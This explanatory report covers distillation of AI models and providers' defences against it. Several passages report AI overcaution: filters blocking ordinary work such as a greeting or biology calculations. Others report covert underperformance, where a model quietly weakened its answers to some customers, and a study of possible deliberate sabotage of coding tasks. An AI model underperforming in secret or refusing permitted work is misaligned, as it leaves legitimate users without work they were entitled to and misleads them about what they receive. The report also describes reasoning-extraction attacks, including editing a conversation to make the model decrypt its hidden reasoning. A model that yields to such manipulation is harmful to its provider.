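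After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces did better only with the largest computing budget tested, and did worse than the other student with smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher budgets. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit how much hacking ability a copy gains.

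The result fits Lambert's argument. A laboratory that is good at reinforcement learning may be able to make up for much of what the summaries leave out. It is unsettled how generally this holds. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* points to conflicting findings on whether distillation or reinforcement learning, used alone, improves a model's reasoning more.

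Hiding the traces works only if copyists can't trick the model into revealing them. OpenAI tested this with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses and tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

A failed attempt costs the attacker more when the model gives a normal answer than when it refuses, because the attacker also pays for the output. At 5 cents an attempt, a full trace would cost about 9 cents at the old success rate and $25 at the new one. That is a far bigger increase than the one from billing for refusals at a 99% block rate. However, these are average success rates, and an attacker would stick to whichever attack worked best.

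Anthropic has blocked another route by changing its API. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, customers could previously edit the messages or instructions around a piece of Claude's reasoning mid-conversation. New accounts can no longer do this on several recent models, and no account can on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses but offers alternatives for only some of them, so this restriction also burdens honest customers.

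### What failed attempts give away

A copyist who keeps trying also gives the provider evidence. If a filter blocks 90% of a copyist's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary customer's, a copyist's request is 900 times as likely to be blocked. If one account in 1,000 is copying the model, a single block raises the probability that the blocked account is doing so from 0.1% to about 47%. A second block would raise it to more than 99% if the two blocks were independent.

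Repeated blocks are often weak evidence of malice, because one harmless standard prompt can set off the filter again and again. Blocks on many different wordings of the same request are much stronger evidence, because an ordinary customer has little reason to keep looking for a way around a refusal.

A provider can also use failed and successful attempts to link accounts that look harmless individually. In July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests over two days that used the same method to extract reasoning. They came from more than 4,000 users, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few for any volume limit to catch. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, investigators then followed related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

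Timing can also help. Anthropic saw an active campaign switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Banning accounts on this evidence shortens their lives, which raises the copyist's costs through the last term of the formula, *a* / *L*. If the provider bans an account after *k* blocked requests, the account yields *k*(1 − *b*)/*b* usable answers on average. With a ban after 20 blocks and a 90% block rate, that is 2.2 answers. If the account cost $10 to set up (an invented figure), each answer would carry $4.50 in account costs, 100 times what billing for the refusals adds.

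On these assumptions, the ban adds more to the attacker's costs than the billing does whenever *a* / *k* is greater than *i*. In the example, a $10 account spread over 20 blocks costs 50 cents per block, while the input costs half a cent. Billing would add more only if accounts cost less than 10 cents each.

A fixed limit on blocked requests would be a poor rule because heavy legitimate customers would eventually reach it too. The provider would do better to look at the share of an account's requests that it blocks and how much their wording varies.

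## What providers report about the campaigns they caught

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described attempts to copy their models, with Anthropic giving the most detail. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company of trying to copy its models, and in October it reported how well its new defences were working. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because it comes from the companies' own investigations. But it concerns real copyists, while the experiments described earlier used simulated ones.

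### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier to three Chinese laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grades to use as rewards in training, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
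| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges. The subject of its requests would not have distinguished it from ordinary customers, since Anthropic advertises Claude for long engineering tasks and many software companies use it for them. DeepSeek's political requests were more distinctive, because few ordinary customers would want them in bulk. It had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

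### How Anthropic recognised them

Anthropic considers three features typical of distillation queries: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training. Queries from the labelling firm in the earlier example have the first two, and its explained decisions could be mistaken for the third.

Requests for reasoning are better evidence. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A tutoring app may also ask for explanations, but it has less reason to ask how Claude arrived at thousands of finished answers.

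Links between accounts were another clue. The DeepSeek accounts sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or dividing requests among accounts to get more through and attract less attention. Each sign could be innocent by itself, since two departments of one company may share a credit card and many automated jobs start on the hour.

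Several such clues together are much stronger evidence than one. If one account in 1,000 is malicious and each clue is 30 times as common among malicious accounts, three independent clues raise the probability from 0.1% to about 96%. But the clues may not be independent, since two departments that share a card may well share a schedule and a set of prompts too.

Moonshot was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used different types of account and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic identified it through request metadata, the information sent with a request besides its text, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also used metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers. It does not say which details it used, presumably so that others copying its models won't learn to hide them.

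Anthropic also used information from outside its own systems. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax also made the rapid switch mentioned earlier, moving nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model. Many honest developers try a new model on its first day, so the switch is suspicious mainly because so many linked accounts made it together.

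Much of this evidence depends on mistakes by the copyists. One who used separate payment methods, varied the timing and kept staff details out of the metadata would have been harder to catch, so the campaigns Anthropic describes may be more careless than the ones it missed.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so it could also close these accounts once it knew who was using them, whatever they did with the answers. It would lack this advantage against many other copyists. For example, an American start-up that opened one account in its own name and secretly trained a rival model would break no regional rule. Anthropic would then have to establish the start-up's purpose, which it could not do from traffic alone, as the case of the two companies with identical complaint data shows.

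### A few hundred exchanges per account

The accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each, but the average varied widely between laboratories. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts. If that means between 200 and 1,000, its accounts averaged between 3,400 and 17,000 exchanges each, and those of the other two laboratories averaged about 550 to 570.

Anthropic reported a larger campaign in June. In a letter to two US senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of making more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that they targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and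 carry out long tasks.

That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. An office worker who uses Claude regularly could easily have that many.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 1,000 exchanges a month, the average account in the Alibaba-linked campaign would have stayed under the limit, because it made about 770 a month. But the labelling firm would have needed more than 16 years to process its 200,000 complaints.

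Detectors that judge queries in batches have a similar problem. At 26 queries a day, an account would take almost two months to fill one of the 1,500-query windows that Liu and colleagues used, longer than the campaign lasted. If Anthropic had known which accounts to combine, the campaign's total of about 640,000 queries a day would have filled a window every three or four minutes.

Combining accounts at random would probably have failed to expose the campaign. Lambert's highest estimate for an exchange was 25,000 tokens. If all of those were output at $25 per million tokens, the campaign would have cost $18 million. Anthropic earned roughly $11.6 billion that quarter, or $5.7 billion in 45 days, so the campaign would have supplied about 0.3% of that. If the campaign's share of queries was similar, a random window of 1,500 queries would have contained four or five from the campaign. Liu and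 colleagues' detector missed about four windows in ten even when 75 of the queries came from an attacker.

Anthropic therefore has to link accounts before it can learn much from their queries. It says it has built tools to identify coordinated activity across many accounts, as well as classifiers to detect signs of distillation in API traffic.

### Proxy networks

Laboratories in China get around Anthropic's regional restrictions by buying access from proxy networks, which open many accounts under false details. A proxy network forwards each customer's request through one of its accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic can see the account but cannot directly see the customer behind it.

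One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. By October, Anthropic was describing networks that controlled hundreds of thousands of accounts, using false identities and stolen payment methods, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. A network that uses stolen payment methods may not care much about Anthropic's prices, which weakens the case for deterring copyists by charging more.

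The network with 20,000 accounts also mixed copyists' requests with those of unrelated customers. Suppose 100 of a proxy account's 1,000 requests come from a copyist, and the other 900 come from people who want help with emails and homework. By the rule given earlier, because the copyist's share is only 10%, a test might need up to 100 times as many queries as it would if they all came from the copyist.

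Mixed traffic also makes a detector's errors harder to define. People using the account for emails and homework aren't copying anything, but they lose access if Anthropic closes it. Anthropic would presumably count the ban as correct, because the account was fraudulent. A researcher measuring how well the detector identifies copying might count 90% of the blocked requests as mistakes.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, far more than the average account in the February campaigns. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used. Resellers evidently differ in how much traffic they send through each account,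 so the volume per account is not a reliable way to identify them.

The same document reports that in May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator had access again within days and was soon using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means the service doesn't keep customers' requests, so investigators have much less to analyse later. This case did not involve distillation, but someone trying to distil a model could use the same routes.

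Malicious traffic can also come from an honest customer's account. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies its software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A check of that customer's identity and payment history would have found nothing wrong.

In one case involving Moonshot, according to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that requests to the company's Kimi models were secretly sent to Claude. Anthropic says one came from a user affiliated with China's military who wanted to analyse video surveillance of a particular person. If Moonshot stored Claude's answers, it could have trained on them. Real users wrote these queries for their own purposes, so Anthropic could not tell them from ordinary use by their wording and would have to notice how they reached it.

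### What OpenAI and Google saw

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and of adopting new, disguised methods of getting past OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026).

In passages quoted by Reuters and published by The News, OpenAI says it observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees who were developing ways around its access restrictions. It says they hid where their requests came from by using third-party routers (services that pass requests on to other companies' models) and other means, and wrote code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. Hiding the source is better evidence of misuse than automatic collection, because a customer with permission would have little need to hide. Automatic collection is not suspicious in itself, since APIs exist for programs to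 use.

Wildeford reports in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI also described attacks that aimed to recreate the whole process of training a model. An attacker with that aim would need many kinds of output, such as invented tasks, worked answers and grades, so its requests might look less repetitive than those of an attacker copying a single skill.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day OpenAI sent its memo, describes a campaign in which an attacker used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that the attacker probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across many kinds of tasks. Google's systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning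 traces.

Anthropic treats a narrow focus as a sign of distillation, while Google based its conclusion about the Gemini campaign partly on the variety of questions. Both can be right, because some copyists want one skill and others want many. But a provider that looked only for narrow, repetitive traffic could miss a campaign like the one against Gemini. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Gemini's attacker all tried to obtain reasoning, which suggests that such attempts are a more dependable sign than how varied the questions are.

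The number of prompts would not have been much help, since a heavy legitimate customer could easily send as many.

Wildeford presents all three companies' disclosures as evidence of campaigns by Chinese firms. But Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and named none of them. Some of those researchers may have been studying extraction rather than building a competing product, and their queries could look much like a competitor's.

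### Anthropic's results in October

In October 2026, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new methods had reduced the number of reasoning tokens copyists extracted by around 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times. On some days the number was too small to measure.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the new defences into controls on where reasoning can go, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and restrictions on persistent offenders, including bans, usage caps and the charge for blocked requests discussed earlier.

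The controls on reasoning make it harder for copyists to combine accounts and models. Older Claude models, which have weaker safeguards, can no longer read traces from recent ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace. A proxy network therefore can't generate a protected trace through one organisation's account and extract it through another's.

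The classifier looks for direct and indirect requests for Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic had internal and external testers try to get past it, then fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic considers the corrected classifier roughly as robust as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons, and puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Using two stages can help to keep that rate low. In a typical system of this kind, a quick first check picks out suspicious requests and a more careful second check examines only those. If the first wrongly picked out 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of these, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.08%. (Anthropic has not published figures like these for its own two stages.)

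A rate below 0.1% is plausible partly because the classifier's task is fairly easy. Most customers have no reason to request Claude's full protected reasoning, so such a request resembles the behaviour in the earlier table that ordinary customers never show. It is harder to tell a copyist from a labelling firm when both want ordinary answers, and the 0.1% figure does not apply to that task.

The fall of 90 to 99% is similarly limited because it measures reasoning tokens, not how many ordinary answers copyists still collect. This gap is large because MiniMax's campaign, the biggest of the February campaigns, targeted coding and tool use, and a model can learn a lot about both from code and completed tasks.

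Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in less than two hours. An account making 26 exchanges a day would complete about two in that time. A copyist who expected every ban to come that quickly would need millions of accounts, or would have to send requests much faster and risk attracting attention. But Anthropic says only that bans were sometimes this fast. Most may have taken longer, which would make them less of an obstacle.

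Anthropic also got evidence from the attackers' tests of the new defences. According to CNN Chile, one laboratory sent 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for obtaining the reasoning. An honest customer would have little reason to vary requests like that.

Anthropic expects malicious users to keep trying to evade its defences, and expects to keep adapting in response. It says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. There may have been no such attempt, or Anthropic may have missed it.

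### Extraction that nobody counted

Anthropic's figures cover only its own platform, and companies trying to copy its models can go elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing its GLM-5.3 model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model when it found that the safeguards were spoiling its attempts. Someone measuring extraction from Fable 5 alone would have concluded that the safeguards had worked, although Zhipu was still collecting answers from the other two models.

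A US testing centre, CAISSI, later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model released so far for cyber operations. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The rating doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from American models.

Anthropic shares technical clues with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, which makes it harder for a copyist to start again on another platform. But KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured the reported fall itself, without an independent audit, and that the fall does not prove that attackers gave up or stopped using other providers.

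Even on one platform, a fall in known extraction can overstate the fall in total extraction. Suppose copyists were taking 100 million reasoning tokens a week, and the provider knew about 80 million of them. New defences cut the known part by 99%, to 0.8 million, but don't affect the other 20 million. Total extraction falls to 20.8 million, a drop of only 79%. If copyists also move another 20 million tokens to methods the provider can't see, total extraction drops by only 59%, while the provider still reports a 99% drop.

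A provider could try to estimate how many malicious accounts it misses by comparing two detection methods, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. Suppose the provider finds 800 malicious accounts through payment records and 500 by analyzing queries, with 400 on both lists. The query analysis has found half of the accounts on the payment list. If it also finds half of all malicious accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. The two lists contain 900 different accounts, so about 100 remain undetected.

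This works only if the two methods are independent. A copyist careful enough to hide its payment details is probably also careful about its queries, so accounts missing from one list are more likely to be missing from the other. The true number of undetected accounts would then be higher than 100, possibly much higher.

### Replies and doubts

The accused companies did not give their side in the first news reports. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published its article. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately respond after the June letter, and neither did Z.ai in October. Companies often decline to comment on both true and false accusations, so their silence is only weak evidence of whether these are true. Without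 their response, the public has only the accusers' figures and their interpretation of what the traffic was for.

A laboratory could argue that it was testing a competitor's model, which also takes many systematic queries. Fraudulent accounts and disguised routes make that explanation less convincing, although a laboratory in an unsupported country might need them even for a harmless test. Requests for hidden reasoning are harder to explain as testing.

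Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access and often breaks the developer's terms. This definition is reasonable for legal purposes but less useful for detection, because the queries don't show whether the distillation was authorised.

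In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add new restrictions on AI models. Lambert raises a similar doubt about how much the data helps, which cannot be resolved by counting exchanges.

The timing of the disclosures also calls for some caution. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that OpenAI's memo reached Congress while DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model. Anthropic sent its June letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. It wanted the government's help against Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains. The October results appeared the month Anthropic applied to sell shares, when investors had good reason to ask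 how easily rivals could copy Claude.

A company that wants new rules against foreign laboratories has more reason to publicise a large Chinese campaign than a small domestic one, so the published cases are a poor guide to what a typical copyist looks like. The counts may still be accurate, and admitting to 24,000 fraudulent accounts is unflattering to the company.

Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that AI companies' efforts against misuse have had mixed success, and that the companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic faces this trade-off with its accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Copyists exploited these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts, so Anthropic now checks applicants more strictly, including the students, researchers and founders the programmes are meant for.

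## Case reports: ordinary customers caught by the defences

In November 2026, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained on X that Anthropic had restricted his use of Claude because it suspected him of training a competitor. More than 277,000 people viewed the post, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения*.

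The student, surnamed Shao, had automated the preparation of training data for another model. He says a strong open model wrote the examples, while Claude sent out the tasks and analysed the results. Anthropic's systems then moved him from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5 and ended his active sessions. They also blocked work on two kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, one using examples with prepared answers and the other using rewards. Shao publicly accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of double standards, because AI laboratories use large collections of data to build their models.

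Anthropic had not commented publicly when the report appeared, so it is unclear what triggered the restrictions. Part of Shao's account fits Anthropic's documentation. When a classifier declines a request, the customer's software can retry it on another model, and later requests in that conversation may then go straight to the second model for about an hour. One flagged request could therefore seem like a lasting downgrade, but that would not explain why his sessions ended.

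It is also unclear whether Anthropic made a mistake. Its ban on training competing models applies no matter who wrote the training data, so if Shao's model counts as a competitor, the filter may have worked as intended, even though he copied nothing from Claude. If Claude's analysis decided which examples to keep, his requests would also have looked a lot like those of the copyists who used Claude to grade answers. The headline claims mass blocking, but the only evidence is one man's account.

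### Ordinary prompts that set off the filters

Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger its filter for competing-model development. This is one of the filters whose refusals Anthropic bills for, so a customer whose software retries the request on another model pays for both attempts.

The filter that protects Claude's reasoning can catch common prompts. Developers often ask a model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or to include a "reasoning" field in its output, because this can improve the answer or make it easier to check. Anthropic lists both requests as common causes of refusals. The wording that triggers a refusal can also be in a tool's description, where a developer may not think to look.

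The labelling firm in the earlier example asked for a two-sentence explanation of each decision, which Anthropic still allows. Suppose it had instead asked for Claude's full reasoning in a separate field. If the filter blocked all 200,000 requests before any output, the firm would pay about $80 and receive no labels. Testing a few requests first would avoid most of this loss, but a prompt that worked last year might already be running unattended.

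Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals. It tells customers to change the prompt and, if that also fails, to contact support with the request ID. This gives customers some means of appeal, but it helps a developer with one broken prompt more than a researcher whose whole project looks suspicious.

Other safety filters have similar problems. The blog post *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) describes an immunology professor who found that the word "cancer" set off a biology warning, and a botanist whom Claude blocked during photosynthesis calculations. In another case, a developer typed "hi" and Claude returned the greeting, then switched to an older model. In Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a lawyer reports that Claude Fable 5 balked at routine patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products. These filters are meant to prevent biological or other harm,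 so the cases are weak evidence about errors in detecting copyists.

### Limits that customers could not see

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard against people using the model to develop other frontier models. The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that prepare training data or designing AI chips. Claude would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the customer. The system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model, listed methods that included changing the customer's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

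Anthropic argued that enforcing its ban on competing models this way avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Most customers never do this kind of work, so the percentage understates the effect on those who do. If AI researchers sent a hypothetical 0.3% of all traffic and every affected request came from them, Claude would weaken its answers to one in ten of their requests. Anthropic's estimate also does not separate harmless requests from harmful ones.

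The Next Web (2026) notes that the restrictions were meant to keep out Chinese laboratories, but the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side. Nathan Lambert, whose doubts about the value of distillation appeared earlier, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for anyone else who tried to do the same. His objection would apply even if the classifier made no mistakes.

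Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now fall back openly to Claude Opus 4.8, and API customers receive a reason, Fortune (2026) reports. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A copyist can learn from visible blocks which wordings fail, so the provider may need a broader filter to stop the copyist from finding one that works. A hidden limit reveals less, but an honest customer may unknowingly rely on a weakened answer.

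A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possible mathematical errors in a published machine-learning paper. The work was of high quality, and the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being notified. Hidden limits therefore tend to produce few specific complaints, even when they affect many people.

### From complaints to error rates

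Once customers know that a provider has secretly weakened answers, they may suspect sabotage whenever a model does badly. The researcher Xinya Du tested this suspicion by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same programming tasks with different explanations of their purpose. *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (unwire.hk, 2026) describes the preliminary results.

In the first round, Claude had to make code for AI chips run faster without changing its results. It succeeded 92% of the time with no explanation, but only 69% when Du said that the code would help train a new model and that nobody would check it. Average working time rose from 608 to 865 seconds.

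The gap in success rates narrowed in a larger repeat, and the results no longer established a fall. In the repeat, Claude also did worse when told only about the training than when also told that nobody would check its work. A model that sabotaged unsupervised work would be expected to do the opposite. In a separate debugging test, Claude found the correct fix all 81 times.

The study does not rule out sabotage, and it involved no actual distillation. But someone who had seen only the first round could easily have posted a convincing complaint about it.

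Even accurate complaints do not show how often a detector makes mistakes, because only some wrongly flagged customers complain, and their complaints do not show how many customers the detector did not flag. If one in 100,000 of Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers were wrongly flagged, that would be about 400 customers, enough to fill many news articles. A much higher error rate could attract less attention if most of the customers affected reworded their requests or moved to another provider.

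Some complainants may also have broken the rules. A copyist whose account is closed has every reason to say it was doing research, and outsiders usually cannot check. Successful appeals would be better evidence, because the provider has reviewed the case and reversed its decision, but they leave out customers who never appealed.

A provider could estimate its false-positive rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the accounts it flags. The estimate would still depend on how well investigators could tell a copyist from a researcher.

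### A rule that applies whoever the customer is

Preserved thinking, the restriction on editing conversations mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by blocking a technique without trying to identify copyists.

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. The customer's software sends them back with each new message so that Claude can build on its earlier work. Anthropic found that people could edit the part of the conversation that came before a block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt (the standing instructions), tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer has opted for this, removes the affected reasoning and continues.

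The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. An honest start-up that opened its account in September therefore faces a restriction on these four models that a competitor with an account from July does not. The rule also applies to access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

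Developers had good reasons to edit conversations. For example, a coding agent's history can grow so long that it becomes expensive to send, so the agent's software replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic offers the following alternatives.

| What the developer used to do | What Anthropic offers instead | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise older messages | Anthropic's own summarising feature | Still in beta |
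| Add or remove tools during a session | A way to change tools without editing earlier messages | Still in beta |
| Insert reminders into earlier messages | Add new instructions later in the conversation | Some models do not accept system messages there |
| Delete passwords or personal data | Delete them along with all later reasoning | Claude loses that reasoning |
| Make some other edit | Let the API remove the affected reasoning | Can greatly increase output tokens |

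Anthropic recommends the last option only as a stopgap and gives no figure for the extra tokens. If Claude had to repeat 3,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 points in a long session, the session would cost $3 more at Opus 5.5 prices. A company running 1,000 such sessions a day would pay an extra $3,000 a day until it rewrote its software.

Clubic reports that several developers had to change their integrations because of the new restrictions. Some may save money in the long run, since leaving a conversation unedited lets the API reuse more cached text. Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything.

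Customers also lose some ability to check what they buy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic charges for the full reasoning but shows at most a summary, which it says prevents misuse. Anthropic warns in *Extended thinking* that the billed output token count will not match the count customers can see.

### Checking who the customer is

If two companies send identical requests, a provider may be able to tell them apart only by finding out who they are. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic reportedly asks accounts it has flagged as suspicious for identity documents, including government-issued ones, and also looks at signals such as the time zone on a user's computer.

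Anthropic says it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to companies under Chinese control, including their subsidiaries outside China. It needs to know who its customers are to enforce this restriction, because an engineer at a banned company may ask the same questions as one at a permitted company.

A passport does not show who its holder works for. The Financial Times found that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, and that Ant had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. These engineers could have shown genuine documents. Time zones are also weak evidence, because Singapore, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone as Beijing.

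The check can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. They have to hand over sensitive documents, and some may be unable or unwilling to. A company's account may have hundreds of users, so the provider learns little about the rest by verifying the person who opened it.

A US export-control order had much wider effects in June 2026. It restricted foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone instead of trying to separate the users, as Steptoe reports. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to a Claude system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes. The order was not a measure against copying, but it left ordinary customers without the model for almost three weeks.

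### How the burdens compare

A filter can seriously harm a few customers, while a restriction on everyone usually harms many customers slightly. The invented figures below show how each measure might affect a provider's 10,000 legitimate customers.

| Measure | Legitimate customers affected | Cost to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Checking identity documents | 500 | $100 | $50,000 |
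| Restricting edits to conversations | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |

The restriction costs four times as much as the filter in total, but it costs no single customer more than $1,000. The filter may still be worse for a provider that depends on a few large customers, since one of them could be among the ten. Identity checks look cheap in the table, but it leaves out the loss of privacy and any customers who refuse the checks.

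The measures also work against different copyists. Preserved thinking makes reasoning harder to extract, even for a copyist Anthropic has never noticed. Neither it nor the filter for reasoning requests stops someone from training a model on ordinary answers, but an identity check might.

Honest customers can usually deal with a fixed rule more easily than with a suspicion of misuse. A developer whose edited conversation fails the check gets an error message that identifies the problem, and can test a fix before using it on real work. Shao would have to persuade Anthropic that his project was permitted, possibly without knowing which request had raised suspicion.

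## Testing a suspect API for signs of copying, and what the test costs

A provider that fails to notice a customer copying its model can still look for the copy later. Companies that copy a model may sell access to the copy through their own API, usually under pay-per-use pricing. The provider can then buy answers from that API like any other customer and check them for traces of its own model.

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, He, Xu and colleagues (2021) chose to test suspect APIs for copying because commercial APIs set no strict limits on traffic, which they thought made malicious users hard to distinguish from regular ones. The provider marks all its answers in a way that customers are unlikely to notice, and a model trained on those answers learns the marks. The provider then queries the suspect API, counts the marks in its answers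 and calculates how likely an independent model is to produce as many by chance.

### Marks made of ordinary words

In earlier marking schemes, the provider deliberately answered a small random share of queries wrongly and later checked whether the suspect repeated the errors. It did not know who was copying, so it had to store the wrong answers it had given to every customer. Suppose it had answered 10 billion queries, one in 1,000 of them wrongly. It would have 10 million wrong answers stored, and a copyist who had collected 200,000 answers would have received about 200 of them. Testing all 10 million on the suspect at 0.84 cents each would cost $84,000. He et al. warned about this kind of expense.

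A provider can mark its API's answers through word choice. It lists common words that have alternatives, such as "great" and "outstanding", or the British and American spellings of one word. A secret rule picks one version of each word, and the provider uses that version in every answer. For spellings, the rule picks the British form for about half the words and the American form for the rest, a mixture that an independent model is unlikely to share.

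To test a suspect, the provider counts how often any version of the listed words appears (*n*) and how often the chosen version does (*k*). If an independent model picks the chosen version with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least *k* times is:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

He and colleagues also calculated the chance of seeing it at most *k* times, and doubled the smaller of the two chances to get the p-value. In one experiment, each listed word had three versions, so the chosen one would appear about 33% of the time by chance. A copy of a German-to-English translation model used it 92% of the time in 200 test translations, which gave a p-value below 10^−8. The copy scored 30.1 on BLEU, compared with 30.3 without marks. The test still worked when only 10% of the training translations carried marks.

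Some sentences are clumsy, which the averages don't show. One copy produced "a outstanding deal of individual variability" because the rule had replaced "great" regardless of the surrounding phrase.

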